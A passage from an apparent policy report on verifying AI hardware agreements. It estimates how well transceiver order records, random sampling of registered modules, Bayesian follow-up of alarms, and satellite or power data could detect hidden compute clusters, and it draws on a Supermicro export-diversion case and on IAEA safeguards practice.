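| 10,000 | 2,500 | 4,000 accelerators | 9,500 accelerators |
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 400 accelerators | 950 accelerators |

A government agency could manage a review of 2,500 buyers. Most would be cloud companies, telecoms operators, banks, universities or resellers that investigators could clear with public information. The review could therefore find clusters hundreds of times smaller than those detectable from the world total. But this depends on suppliers keeping honest records, investigators combining each buyer's orders from all suppliers and years, and the named buyer being the real user.

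Access to the records is the hardest requirement. Chinese companies have two-thirds of the world market for optical transceivers, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Standard's *Trump's China data center curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying*. Even if the United States and its allies obtained the order books of every non-Chinese supplier, they would see about a third of the market. They could ask American cloud companies what they bought from Chinese suppliers, but that would not help them find a hidden cluster in China. Only an inspectorate that China had agreed to could carry out the full review.

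### A $2.5 billion server case

A recent criminal case bears on how well a company's own checks on orders work. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send AI servers to China without the required US export licences. The Department of Justice's press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, says a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say the company claimed to be the user but passed servers on to customers in China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025. Fortune (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro, which prosecutors have not charged.

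At the 2024 price of about $270,000 for an H100 server, $2.5 billion would buy about 9,300 servers with 74,000 accelerators. The true number is probably lower, because the servers also contained newer, more expensive chips. If one owner had joined all 74,000 accelerators into a single three-tier cluster, the cluster would have needed about 259,000 modules, or 0.4 per cent of the roughly 65 million that suppliers shipped in 2024 and 2025 (own arithmetic). No test on the world total could have detected a purchase that small.

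A country-level test would probably have failed too. The servers went to several customers in China, who could have bought their modules from Chinese makers, and that market is too large for the purchases to be noticeable. If the modules had instead gone through Southeast Asia with the servers, about 130,000 a year would have been too few to detect reliably in the table's medium-sized market, but more than enough in its small one.

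Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits as the customer's purchases grew, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors also say that the defendants helped to produce false leases to show that the customer had enough data-centre space, which suggests that someone had compared the purchases with the space. An inspectorate would apply essentially the same test to an order for transceivers, and in this case the test pointed to the right customer.

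The shipments continued despite the suspicion. Prosecutors allege that two of the defendants, a co-founder of Supermicro and the general manager of its Taiwan office, used their positions to get the holds lifted and to influence the audits. They also allege that the group showed non-working replicas to the company's auditors in August 2025 and prepared some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December. An order check is therefore much stronger if the inspectors do not work for the seller and can confirm that the equipment they see is what the seller shipped.

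The Department of Justice says the FBI and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau investigated the case but does not explain what prompted the investigation. It could have started with an audit, an informant or something else, so the case is weak evidence that purchase records alone would have exposed the scheme.

One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty. He entered the plea in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that the court will sentence Sun in September 2027 and that Steven Chang, the Taiwan manager, has not appeared in court. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. His trial has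 moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

Transceiver suppliers may have less reason to question their customers than Supermicro had. US law restricts exports of AI servers to China, so a server maker risks prosecution if it ignores a suspicious customer. The sums are also smaller, since at $410 each the 259,000 modules would have cost about $106 million, or 4 per cent of the price of the servers (own arithmetic). Governments that want transceiver suppliers to make similar checks will probably have to require them by law.

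### Purchases within a known buyer's orders

Reviewing unfamiliar buyers does not help if the modules go to an expected buyer. Suppose a cloud company buys 10 million modules a year and uses 350,000 of them in an undeclared cluster. The supplier would see a regular customer placing a plausible order. The company might be hiding the cluster for its own benefit or because a government told it to.

An inspectorate would have to estimate how many modules the company's declared sites need and compare this with how many the company bought. If the estimate has an error of 5 per cent, the detection limit is 1.6 million modules, enough for about 470,000 accelerators. To detect a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the error has to fall to about 1 per cent (own arithmetic). That accuracy is hard to reach for a company with dozens of sites, several generations of equipment and construction projects that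 change during the year.

Spare parts alone could account for the difference. With the 5 per cent allowance assumed earlier, the company would buy 500,000 spares a year, more than the hidden cluster needs in total. An inspectorate could ask the company to list every module as installed, in storage, failed or returned. The inspectorate would then have to check the list against real equipment, which means tracing modules after delivery.

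A cluster is harder to hide in a smaller company's orders. If the company buys 500,000 modules a year, an extra 350,000 increases its purchases by 70 per cent, which even a crude estimate of its needs would reveal. Few companies could therefore hide a cluster of 100,000 accelerators in their normal orders, and an agreement could reasonably require much more detailed records from them than from everyone else.

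### The proposed US ban on Chinese transceivers

The United States may soon start collecting information about where transceivers come from, for reasons unrelated to hidden clusters. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, wants to ban imports of new Chinese transceiver models because officials fear that China could use them to steal data or disrupt data centres. By mid-November 2026 the plan was moving forward despite opposition from Amazon, Google, Meta and others, but it was not final and the administration could still drop it, according to the Reuters article in The Standard.

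According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the FCC would probably use its Covered List of equipment that it will not authorise for security reasons. The list originally named particular companies, such as Huawei. Since December 2025 the FCC has also added whole product types made outside the United States. *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026), a summary from 25 November by the law firm Steptoe, lists these as drones, routers, power inverters and advanced robots, and does not mention transceivers. Importers can keep selling models that the FCC authorised before a listing.

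Even a published listing can change quickly. The FCC narrowed its drone ban within two weeks because the original was too broad, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. Transceivers would be even harder to ban, since US companies told officials they might need up to ten years to comply.

A listing would create some useful records. Steptoe notes that manufacturers applying for an exemption have to describe their ownership and supply chains in detail. In a July order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the FCC also asks for comments on requiring a hardware bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and on registering equipment that suppliers currently certify themselves. If these requirements covered transceivers, a government could look up who makes a given model, where, and with which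 parts.

A rule based on the place of production would also push importers to find out which factory made their modules, which the brand does not reliably show. Fusion Worldwide warns that a module with a Western label may still come from China, and Applied Optoelectronics, an American company, has a factory in Ningbo as well as plants in Texas and Taiwan.

The US rules would not identify the user of a module, because the FCC authorises product models, and a single authorisation could cover all 350,000 modules in a hidden cluster. An inspectorate would need a record of the buyer and delivery address for each module, or at least each shipment. The rules would also cover only equipment that enters the American market, so they would provide no information about a cluster built in another country with modules bought there.

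The ban might not affect today's modules. *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the administration has considered limiting the ban to modules that run at 3.2 terabits per second, twice the speed of the fastest ones now shipping in volume. Data centres are not expected to install 3.2-terabit modules before 2029.

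## Tracing a random sample of shipped modules

If suppliers registered every module they shipped, inspectors could look for a hidden cluster without predicting demand. They could pick serial numbers at random, ask each owner to produce the module, and investigate any that were missing. If lawful owners could find every module they had bought, about 700 picks would give a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one module from a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, however fast the market was growing. But owners lose equipment and keep poor records. If they cannot find 1 per cent of their modules, detecting the same cluster by simply counting missing modules takes about 7,000 picks, and detecting a cluster of 10,000 takes 1.1 million.

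### The register and the draw

When a module leaves the factory, the supplier would record its serial number, speed, buyer and delivery address. Later owners would record any resale, move or scrapping. Inspectors would draw a random sample from these records, which form the sampling frame, using a method that owners can neither predict nor influence. The owner of each sampled module would have a short deadline to show where the module is.

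Much of the data needed for tracing already exists. Makers print a serial number on each module and store it in a small memory inside, with the maker's name, the part number and the date of manufacture. A switch can read that memory, so a network operator can list the modules in its ports without touching them. Suppliers keep records of what they shipped and to whom. Large cloud buyers also have their own reasons to check what they receive. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, summarises a meeting where speakers from Google and Microsoft argued that cloud companies have to verify that their hardware is authentic and cannot do it alone. They were discussing chips, but the same companies buy much of the world's optics.

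Nobody has joined these records. Two makers can use the same serial number, so a shared register would also need the maker's name. When a module is sold through NVIDIA or a reseller, the records do not link its maker to its final buyer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a similar gap for accelerators. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has licence applications and export filings. These can be used to total past shipments, but they do not show what is at a site today. Foreign data centres with a special authorisation must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the general record-keeping rules do not require such logs.

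Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of chip owners. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes adding a chain of custody, under which the last company to take responsibility for a chip is held accountable if it disappears. The same rule for transceivers would give resellers a strong reason to record their sales.

Inspectors could visit the module, watch over video while staff unplug it, or have the owner send it in. Avellar and Grunewald suggest having the owner send it in when the item is a chip. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chosen chip by an established courier to a nearby US embassy or consulate, so a chip already smuggled abroad would probably arrive late or not at all. This method suits transceivers better than chips, because staff can unplug a transceiver by hand and it does not store the data that passes through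 it. However, inspectors would learn nothing from a mailed module about the building it came from.

### How many modules to draw

Let f be the share of registered modules that are in the hidden cluster. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − f, and n draws all miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If P is the wanted chance of drawing at least one hidden module, the inspectorate needs (1 − f)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − P. Taking logarithms gives the sample size:

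n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

For 100,000 accelerators on NVIDIA's three-tier plan, f is 350,000 ÷ 80 million, or 0.4375 per cent. With P at 95 per cent, n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.995625) = 2.996 ÷ 0.004385, or about 683 draws. The table applies the formula to the other cluster sizes. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| Accelerators | Hidden modules, middle estimate | Share of 80 million | Draws, middle estimate | Draws, low-optics design |
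|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 0.003% | 96,000 | 228,000 |
| 10,000 | 25,000 | 0.03% | 9,600 | 23,000 |
| 100,000 | 350,000 | 0.44% | 700 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 million | 4.4% | 67 | 200 |

This calculation does not require a market forecast. If the market doubles, inspectors have to draw twice as many modules to find the same cluster, but they do not have to explain why it doubled. They can also sample again in later years, because a module in a hidden cluster stays missing for as long as the cluster runs. A shipment test works only during the year or two when the purchase takes place. Drawing 230 modules from a single year's shipments in each of three years gives the same chance of success as drawing about 700 at once.

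In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) worked out a closely related scheme for accelerators. At occasional random moments, each chip would store a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. Inspectors would draw chips at random from a directory of owners, check the serial numbers and read the fingerprints. A single chip with a fingerprint from a forbidden training run would be enough, because the owner would then have to account for the whole run.

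In one of Shavit's examples, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year, out of 10 million worldwide, to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. The number is high because such a run needs only about 1,300 chips for a month, and because inspectors have to draw a new sample of about 19,000 every month (both figures are this report's own calculations).

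A transceiver stores no trace of a training run. Inspectors can only check whether they can find a sampled module, and a missing module is much weaker evidence than a stored trace of a forbidden run would be.

### Random checks in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have long used this kind of sampling. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, Krieger and Burr of the IAEA explain that the agency measures a sampling plan by the probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a "significant quantity". A significant quantity is roughly the material for one bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms.

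The number of items inspectors have to check depends on how few a violator can empty, as *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* sets out. Suppose a store has 1,000 containers with a kilogram of plutonium in each. A thief has to empty eight of them to make a bomb, so inspectors have to check about 310 for a 95 per cent chance of opening an empty one (own arithmetic). A cluster of 100,000 accelerators takes hundreds of thousands of modules, so one check per 117,000 modules is enough (own arithmetic: 80 million ÷ 683). The low-optics design uses fewer modules, so it nearly triples the number of draws.

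Baker gives figures for the inspections states already accept. In 2019 and 2020 the agency carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year and verified about 25,000 seals, the tamper-indicating tags that inspectors put on containers and equipment. Baker also estimates that it examined about 140,000 items a year during stocktaking, assuming 250 items at each of 560 facilities. The 9,600 draws for a cluster of 10,000 accelerators are well below the number of seals alone, but the 96,000 for a cluster of 1,000 would be nearer the agency's whole workload.

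### Lawful modules that nobody can find

An honest owner may be unable to produce a module because staff threw it away, a subsidiary sold it, or someone mistyped a serial number. None of the sources gives a loss rate for transceivers. The nearest figure comes from Avellar and Grunewald, who cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, staff would replace 360,000 of 80 million transceivers every year, slightly more than the hidden cluster contains (own arithmetic). Most replacements would leave a record, but the register would have to capture it.

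If owners cannot find 1 per cent of lawful modules, 800,000 will be missing, more than twice the number in the cluster. One missing module is therefore very weak evidence of a hidden cluster, and the inspectorate has to check whether more are missing than ordinary losses would explain.

Without a hidden cluster, the missing share p₀ is 1 per cent. With one, all the hidden modules are missing as well as 1 per cent of the rest:

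p₁ = f + (1 − f) × 1% = 0.4375% + 0.9956% = 1.4331%

The number missing also varies by chance from one sample to the next. In a sample of n, the standard error of the missing share is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the inspectorate again allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 5 per cent chance of a miss, the gap between p₀ and p₁ has to cover 1.645 standard errors on each side. Solving for n gives:

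n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The two square roots are 0.0995 and 0.1189, and the shares differ by 0.00433. So n = (1.645 × 0.2184)² ÷ 0.00433², or about 6,900 (own arithmetic). With 7,000 draws, inspectors would expect 70 missing modules without a hidden cluster and 100 with one, and they would raise the alarm at 84.

For a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, the missing share rises only from 1 per cent to 1.0309 per cent. This difference is a fourteenth of the previous one, and because the formula squares this difference, the sample grows about 165-fold to 1.1 million. For a cluster of 1,000, the formula gives 112 million draws, more than there are modules on the register. The table shows how strongly the results depend on the loss rate. All figures are this report's own calculations.

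| Lawful modules nobody can find | Draws for 10,000 accelerators | Draws for 100,000 | Draws for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,600 | 700 | 67 |
| 0.1% | 128,000 | 1,600 | 80 |
| 1% | 1.1 million | 6,900 | 150 |

These figures assume that the inspectorate knows the lawful loss rate exactly, which it would not. If its estimate of the rate has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, the detection limit cannot fall below 3.29 times that, or 0.33 points, which corresponds to about 266,000 modules or 76,000 accelerators. Even checking every module in the world would not lower this limit, because it would show how many modules are missing without improving the estimate of lawful losses. To find a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, inspectors would have to know the lawful loss rate to within about 0.01 points (own arithmetic).

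Better records would reduce the lawful losses and make them easier to estimate. Scrapping is the obvious place to start, since without good records an owner could write off 350,000 working modules as broken. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes verified decommissioning of AI chips, like that used for chemical and nuclear materials, so that nobody can resell supposedly dead ones. Baker suggests having inspectors watch the destruction, or making owners store retired chips until they are obsolete. Storing transceivers would cost little, since an owner could put failed modules in a crate for inspectors to count once and seal.

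Nuclear accountants call the difference between recorded and measured stock "material unaccounted for". According to *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (2016), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines each facility's estimate of this gap with its inspectors' measurements to watch for diversion. Some gap is unavoidable because nobody can measure powders and liquids perfectly. This matters in a large plant, where a tiny fraction of a year's throughput is enough for a bomb. Transceivers can be counted, so with good records the gap could in principle be much smaller.

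### Using the pattern of missing modules

Inspectors would need the 1.1 million draws only if they ignored everything except the total. In practice they would investigate mismatches between records and observations, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary calls discrepancies. Inspectors first look for an innocent cause, and a discrepancy that nobody can explain may lead to a finding that material is missing.

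Modules delivered with a hidden one are likely to be hidden too. If a buyer diverts a whole delivery, every module in it will be missing, whereas lawful losses are mostly scattered. Inspectors could therefore ask for two more modules from the same delivery whenever a sampled one is missing. To find a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, they would make 9,600 draws. About 96 of the modules drawn would be missing for lawful reasons and three because they were in the cluster. If lawful losses are independent, both extra modules would also be missing in only one in 10,000 of the lawful cases, so the risk of a false alarm across all 96 is about 1 per cent. This method takes about 9,800 checks instead of 1.1 million (own arithmetic).

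Whole deliveries can also be lost lawfully, for example when a reseller goes bankrupt or a warehouse burns down. If a tenth of lawful losses happened this way, about ten of the 96 would have missing neighbours, and inspectors would have to investigate some 13 cases to find the three that mattered, which is still manageable. The larger weakness is that a buyer who knew the rule could evade it by sending only one module in ten from each delivery to the hidden site.

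Inspectors would counter that tactic by comparing each large buyer's loss rate with the expected rate. Suppose a cloud company has bought 10 million modules and put 350,000 in a hidden cluster. About 4.5 per cent of its modules would be missing instead of 1 per cent, and 210 draws from that company would be enough to detect the difference. Testing five companies of this size while keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent takes about 270 draws each, or 1,400 in total. If a company were hiding only 10,000 accelerators, inspectors would need about 20,000 draws from it (own arithmetic).

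Sampling by region works for the same reason. Suppose the world is divided into 80 markets of a million modules each, and one market contains all 350,000 hidden modules. Drawing 16 modules in each market, and raising an alarm if three or more from the same market are missing, would find the cluster about 96 per cent of the time, with a 4 per cent chance of any false alarm. That is 1,280 draws worldwide, less than a fifth of the 6,900 needed without dividing by region (own arithmetic). This advantage disappears if the owner registers the modules to addresses in many countries.

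Inspectors could also sample deliveries instead of modules. Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor would follow a chip shipment through its purchase order, invoice, bill of lading and warehouse receipt. A whole delivery seldom goes missing, so the lawful failure rate should be lower than for single modules. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a sample of about 1,600 deliveries would be enough for the 100,000-accelerator cluster. But this check traces the modules only as far as the loading dock, and the buyer could move them elsewhere afterwards.

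With electronic records, the inspectorate could match every delivery instead of sampling. The IAEA already does something similar with nuclear material. Every quarter it sends states a list of the shipments and receipts it could not match, ignoring amounts below about 0.002 of a significant quantity. The same cut-off would be 700 modules if the significant quantity were 350,000 modules, or 50 if it were 25,000 (own arithmetic).

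Sampling switches would take about as many draws, because 3,500 switches out of the 0.8 million that an all-NVIDIA market would need is the same 0.44 per cent. Fewer would go missing for innocent reasons, since switches are large and expensive enough to be hard to misplace. A working switch can also list the modules plugged into it, up to 72 in NVIDIA's design (own arithmetic, from 144 ports at two per module). Because those modules are all in one place, checking them is little better than a single draw for finding a hidden cluster, but an inspector could use them to check quickly how accurate the owner's records are.

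### Copied labels, old stock and unregistered modules

Cheating on the sample could be cheap. In 7,000 draws, inspectors would pick about 31 modules from the hidden cluster, so the owner would need to produce only 31 convincing copies rather than account for 350,000 modules. It could relabel 31 spares of the same type and rewrite their memories, at a cost of about $13,000 in modules (own arithmetic, at $410 each). Sellers of compatible optics routinely program this memory to make a module work in a particular brand of switch, so the skill is common.

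The Supermicro prosecution suggests that smugglers would try to deceive inspectors. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment says that the replica servers carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. They advise inspectors to check on arrival that the company's representatives match the names and credentials the company submitted beforehand, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works. A relabelled transceiver would still work, so it would pass the last test.

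Accelerators are harder to copy than transceivers. Shavit notes that makers often burn the serial number into the chip, and recent AI chips also contain a secret cryptographic key that can be used to verify their identity. Transceiver makers would have to add something similar before a sample could be trusted when a determined state is trying to cheat, and the change would not protect modules already in use.

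An owner could also fetch the real module from the hidden cluster. A deadline of 24 to 48 hours makes this difficult if the module has to cross a border, but a van can cover most distances within a country overnight. If the owner retrieved half the drawn modules in time, the sample for 100,000 accelerators would have to grow from 6,900 to about 25,000 (own arithmetic). The owner would have almost no time to do this if an inspector were already in the declared building, named a port and watched someone unplug the module. Such a visit could also expose an undeclared cluster at a declared address, which inspectors could not detect from a module sent by post. Baker adds a rule that sites must keep chips for a minimum period, so that they could not always claim to have just shipped the ones inspectors asked for.

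Sampling from a register of shipped modules cannot find modules that were never registered. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes to catch unauthorised chip production with factory inspectors and cameras, employee interviews, and inventory audits. Transceiver production would be harder to cover. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller in 2023. Cignal AI tracks 40 suppliers of optical components, some of which use contractors for assembly.

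Modules sold before the register began are a similar problem. Suppliers shipped roughly 65 million modules of 400G or faster in 2024 and 2025, and someone who had put aside one in 186 of them would have enough for 100,000 accelerators (own arithmetic, based on NVIDIA's three-tier plan). Shavit's scheme has the same gap for older accelerators, but Shavit expects those to matter less as chips improve. Old transceivers should lose value too, though a builder with older accelerators could keep using old transceivers for years. The inspectorate could require owners to register their existing stock. A violator would not comply, but any unregistered module found later would then itself be evidence of a violation.

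### Cost, secrecy and consent

Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners bring them to a central place. At that rate, seven inspectors could make the 7,000 draws in a year, and about ten could make the 9,800 checks. The 1.1 million draws would take about 1,100 inspectors, about four times the 280 the IAEA had in 2021 (own arithmetic). Transceivers could be quicker to check than chips because inspectors would have no stored fingerprints to read, but visits would take longer if the sample were spread over thousands of sites.

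The register would probably cost more than the draws. It would gain about 80 million entries a year and need a correction whenever someone sold, moved or scrapped a module. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that BIS could take on much more inspection work, even with the $450 million the US administration has requested for the agency in 2027. They would give much of the work to exporters and accredited private auditors. For return requests, they suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, because embassy staff would need secure storage and training to recognise fakes.

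Companies would worry more about the register than about the occasional missing module, because it would show every supplier's customers and, months in advance, where each cloud company was expanding. The IAEA has formal rules to protect the confidential information it receives, and an inspectorate for AI hardware would need the same. Shavit proposes a technical safeguard for training records, in which the developer hands over only a hash, a short code that does not reveal the record but would no longer match it if anyone altered the record. Suppliers could likewise submit hashed register entries and reveal only the ones inspectors draw. But inspectors who cannot see the names cannot compare buyers or match deliveries, so hashing would rule out the cheaper designs.

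Governments have accepted comparable intrusion before. Baker points out that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But they did so after seeing what nuclear weapons could do, and Baker thinks states are less willing to make sacrifices for verification of AI. Baker and colleagues add that verification can cause harm by exposing secrets and concentrating power, and recommend limiting it to large-scale computing. For optical modules, that could mean registering only those that run at 800G or faster, or only buyers above a certain size. A violator could then use 400G modules or split its purchases among many small buyers.

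China's consent matters most, because its companies make two-thirds of the world's optical transceivers. A Chinese government that was hiding a cluster could refuse the register, or accept it and rely on copied labels. Even without a hidden cluster, China or the United States might refuse to show foreign inspectors every large data centre in the country. Baker observes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. A comparable first step would be a voluntary trial with a few cloud companies and their suppliers. The trial would measure how many modules an honest owner cannot find, though it would not detect a hidden cluster.

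## Judging an alarm, or its absence, alongside other evidence

Most alarms from a purchase test would be false, even if the test were good, because unexplained orders are common and hidden clusters are rare. Suppose investigators have 1,000 orders they cannot explain, and one of them is for a hidden cluster. Their test flags 90 per cent of orders for hidden clusters and 5 per cent of innocent ones. It would flag about 51 orders, about 50 of them innocent. The investigators would then need documents, satellite images and site visits to identify the order for the hidden cluster.

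### The chance that a flagged order is real

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Here it divides the share of orders that are for a hidden cluster and trigger the test by the share of all orders that trigger it:

P(hidden | flagged) = (0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) = 0.0009 ÷ 0.05085 = 1.8%

A flag therefore raises the probability that an order is for a hidden cluster from 0.1 per cent to 1.8 per cent. If the test does not flag an order, the probability falls to about 0.01 per cent (own arithmetic).

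The 90 per cent detection rate and 5 per cent false-alarm rate are assumptions, since nobody has measured either for transceiver orders. Reducing false alarms would help more than catching more hidden orders. Catching every hidden order would raise the probability that a flagged order is hidden to only 2 per cent, while flagging 1 per cent of innocent orders instead of 5 would raise it to 8 per cent (own arithmetic). Investigators also won't know how many hidden orders there are, and they would still have 50 flagged orders to work through if there were none.

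### Sorting the flagged orders

Checking documents is the cheapest first step. An end-user statement names who will use the equipment and where, and investigators can compare it with leases, power contracts and accelerator purchases. Suppose this check clears 90 per cent of innocent orders, but good forgeries also get the hidden order cleared 10 per cent of the time. About six orders would remain, each with a 14 per cent chance of being the hidden one, and a small team could visit all their sites. If forgeries succeeded half the time, the hidden order would have only a 45 per cent chance of reaching the site-visit stage (own arithmetic: 0.9 × 0.5). The false leases that prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case suggest that this is a realistic worry.

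Satellite images can help before anyone visits a site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains what an analyst can see at a resolution of 50 centimetres or better, including electrical substations, rows of backup generators and the fans on cooling towers. A large building with only loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. If 300,000 modules are delivered there, they will presumably go on to another site.

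An address also makes imagery much cheaper. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, imaging one square kilometre around each of 51 addresses would cost about $800, while a single pass over a country of 300,000 square kilometres would cost $4.5 million (own arithmetic). However, the Federation of American Scientists study mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and satellite images can't show the chips inside a building.

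Site visits provide the strongest evidence, but they can fail too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, mentions a broker known as William who placed a $120 million order, large enough that NVIDIA had to send staff to check the installation. The study still lists 2,400 chips from William among those that smugglers allegedly diverted, so the visit apparently did not prevent the diversion.

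A buyer would find it harder to evade a count of equipment across all its sites. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, while NVIDIA found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, in storage or at a site that NVIDIA did not count, and the study's model includes the possibility that none were smuggled. A three-tier cluster containing all 50,000 would need about 175,000 modules (own arithmetic). An investigator with order books could check whether Megaspeed or its business partners had bought that many.

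Order records remain useful after the equipment has gone. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender reveals earlier transactions, which makes smuggling easier to detect than to intercept. Similarly, an investigator who confirms one hidden order can check all past orders linked to the same buyer, address or middleman.

### What no alarm means

The more sensitive a test is, the more the absence of an alarm should lower an analyst's estimate that a hidden cluster exists. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a country built a hidden cluster of 100,000 accelerators last year. The table shows how that probability should change if a test on shipments raises no alarm. The false-alarm rate is 5 per cent throughout, and the last column is this report's own calculation.

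| Test | Chance of an alarm if the cluster exists | Probability of a cluster after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| World shipments | 6% | 19.8% |
| Medium-sized national market, NVIDIA's three-tier plan | 97% | 0.8% |
| Medium-sized national market, low-optics design | 33% | 15% |

For world shipments, the probability is (0.2 × 0.94) ÷ (0.2 × 0.94 + 0.8 × 0.95), or 19.8 per cent. It started at 20 per cent, so the analyst has learned almost nothing. The national test looks far better, but the analyst does not know which network design the owner chose. If the two designs are equally likely, the national test lowers the probability to about 8 per cent (own arithmetic).

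Even the good result applies only to modules bought in that country and that year from suppliers who reported honestly, so it does not cover modules stockpiled earlier. Nor does it rule out a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, which the national test would almost always miss. If the government that supplied the records is the suspect, an analyst should lower the assumed chance of an alarm before calculating.

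A negative result also becomes less reassuring with time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third every year. If that continued for two years, training that takes 94,000 accelerators today, roughly the detection limit in the medium-sized market, would take about 10,000 (94,000 ÷ 9, own arithmetic), too few for the same test to detect.

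### What satellites and power records can find

Satellites can find much smaller facilities than the test on world shipments can, as long as the owner is not hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable. They base this on cooling equipment and on a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

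The cooling equipment helps explain this result. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis with counts they take from Pilz and Heim's 2023 study of the data-centre industry. The middle count is only a range between the other two.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
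| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 1,325–30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 |

A facility for 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where a row of cooling towers looks out of place. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A facility for 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance.

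Bayes' rule also applies to these searches. If 3 per cent of small buildings have a cooling tower, a search for cooling towers among 100,000 of them would turn up 3,000 innocent ones (own arithmetic). Clymer's detection rate alone cannot establish how useful the classifier would be in a nationwide search, because that also depends on how often it mistakes an ordinary building for a data centre.

Power records have a similar problem, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw the same kind of large, steady load as a data centre. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. The search also requires electricity companies to cooperate, and an owner can keep a site's consumption out of their records by generating power on site.

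Koopmanschap and Barten's 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of open research, which shows that a facility of that size can be detected but does not establish the smallest facility anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out actively hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The upper end of that range is better read as a judgment than as a measured limit, because they describe the effect of concealment as very uncertain.

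The satellite limit is a limit on power, so the computing capacity that can escape notice will grow as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 41,000 in three years (own arithmetic: 10,000 × 1.6³).

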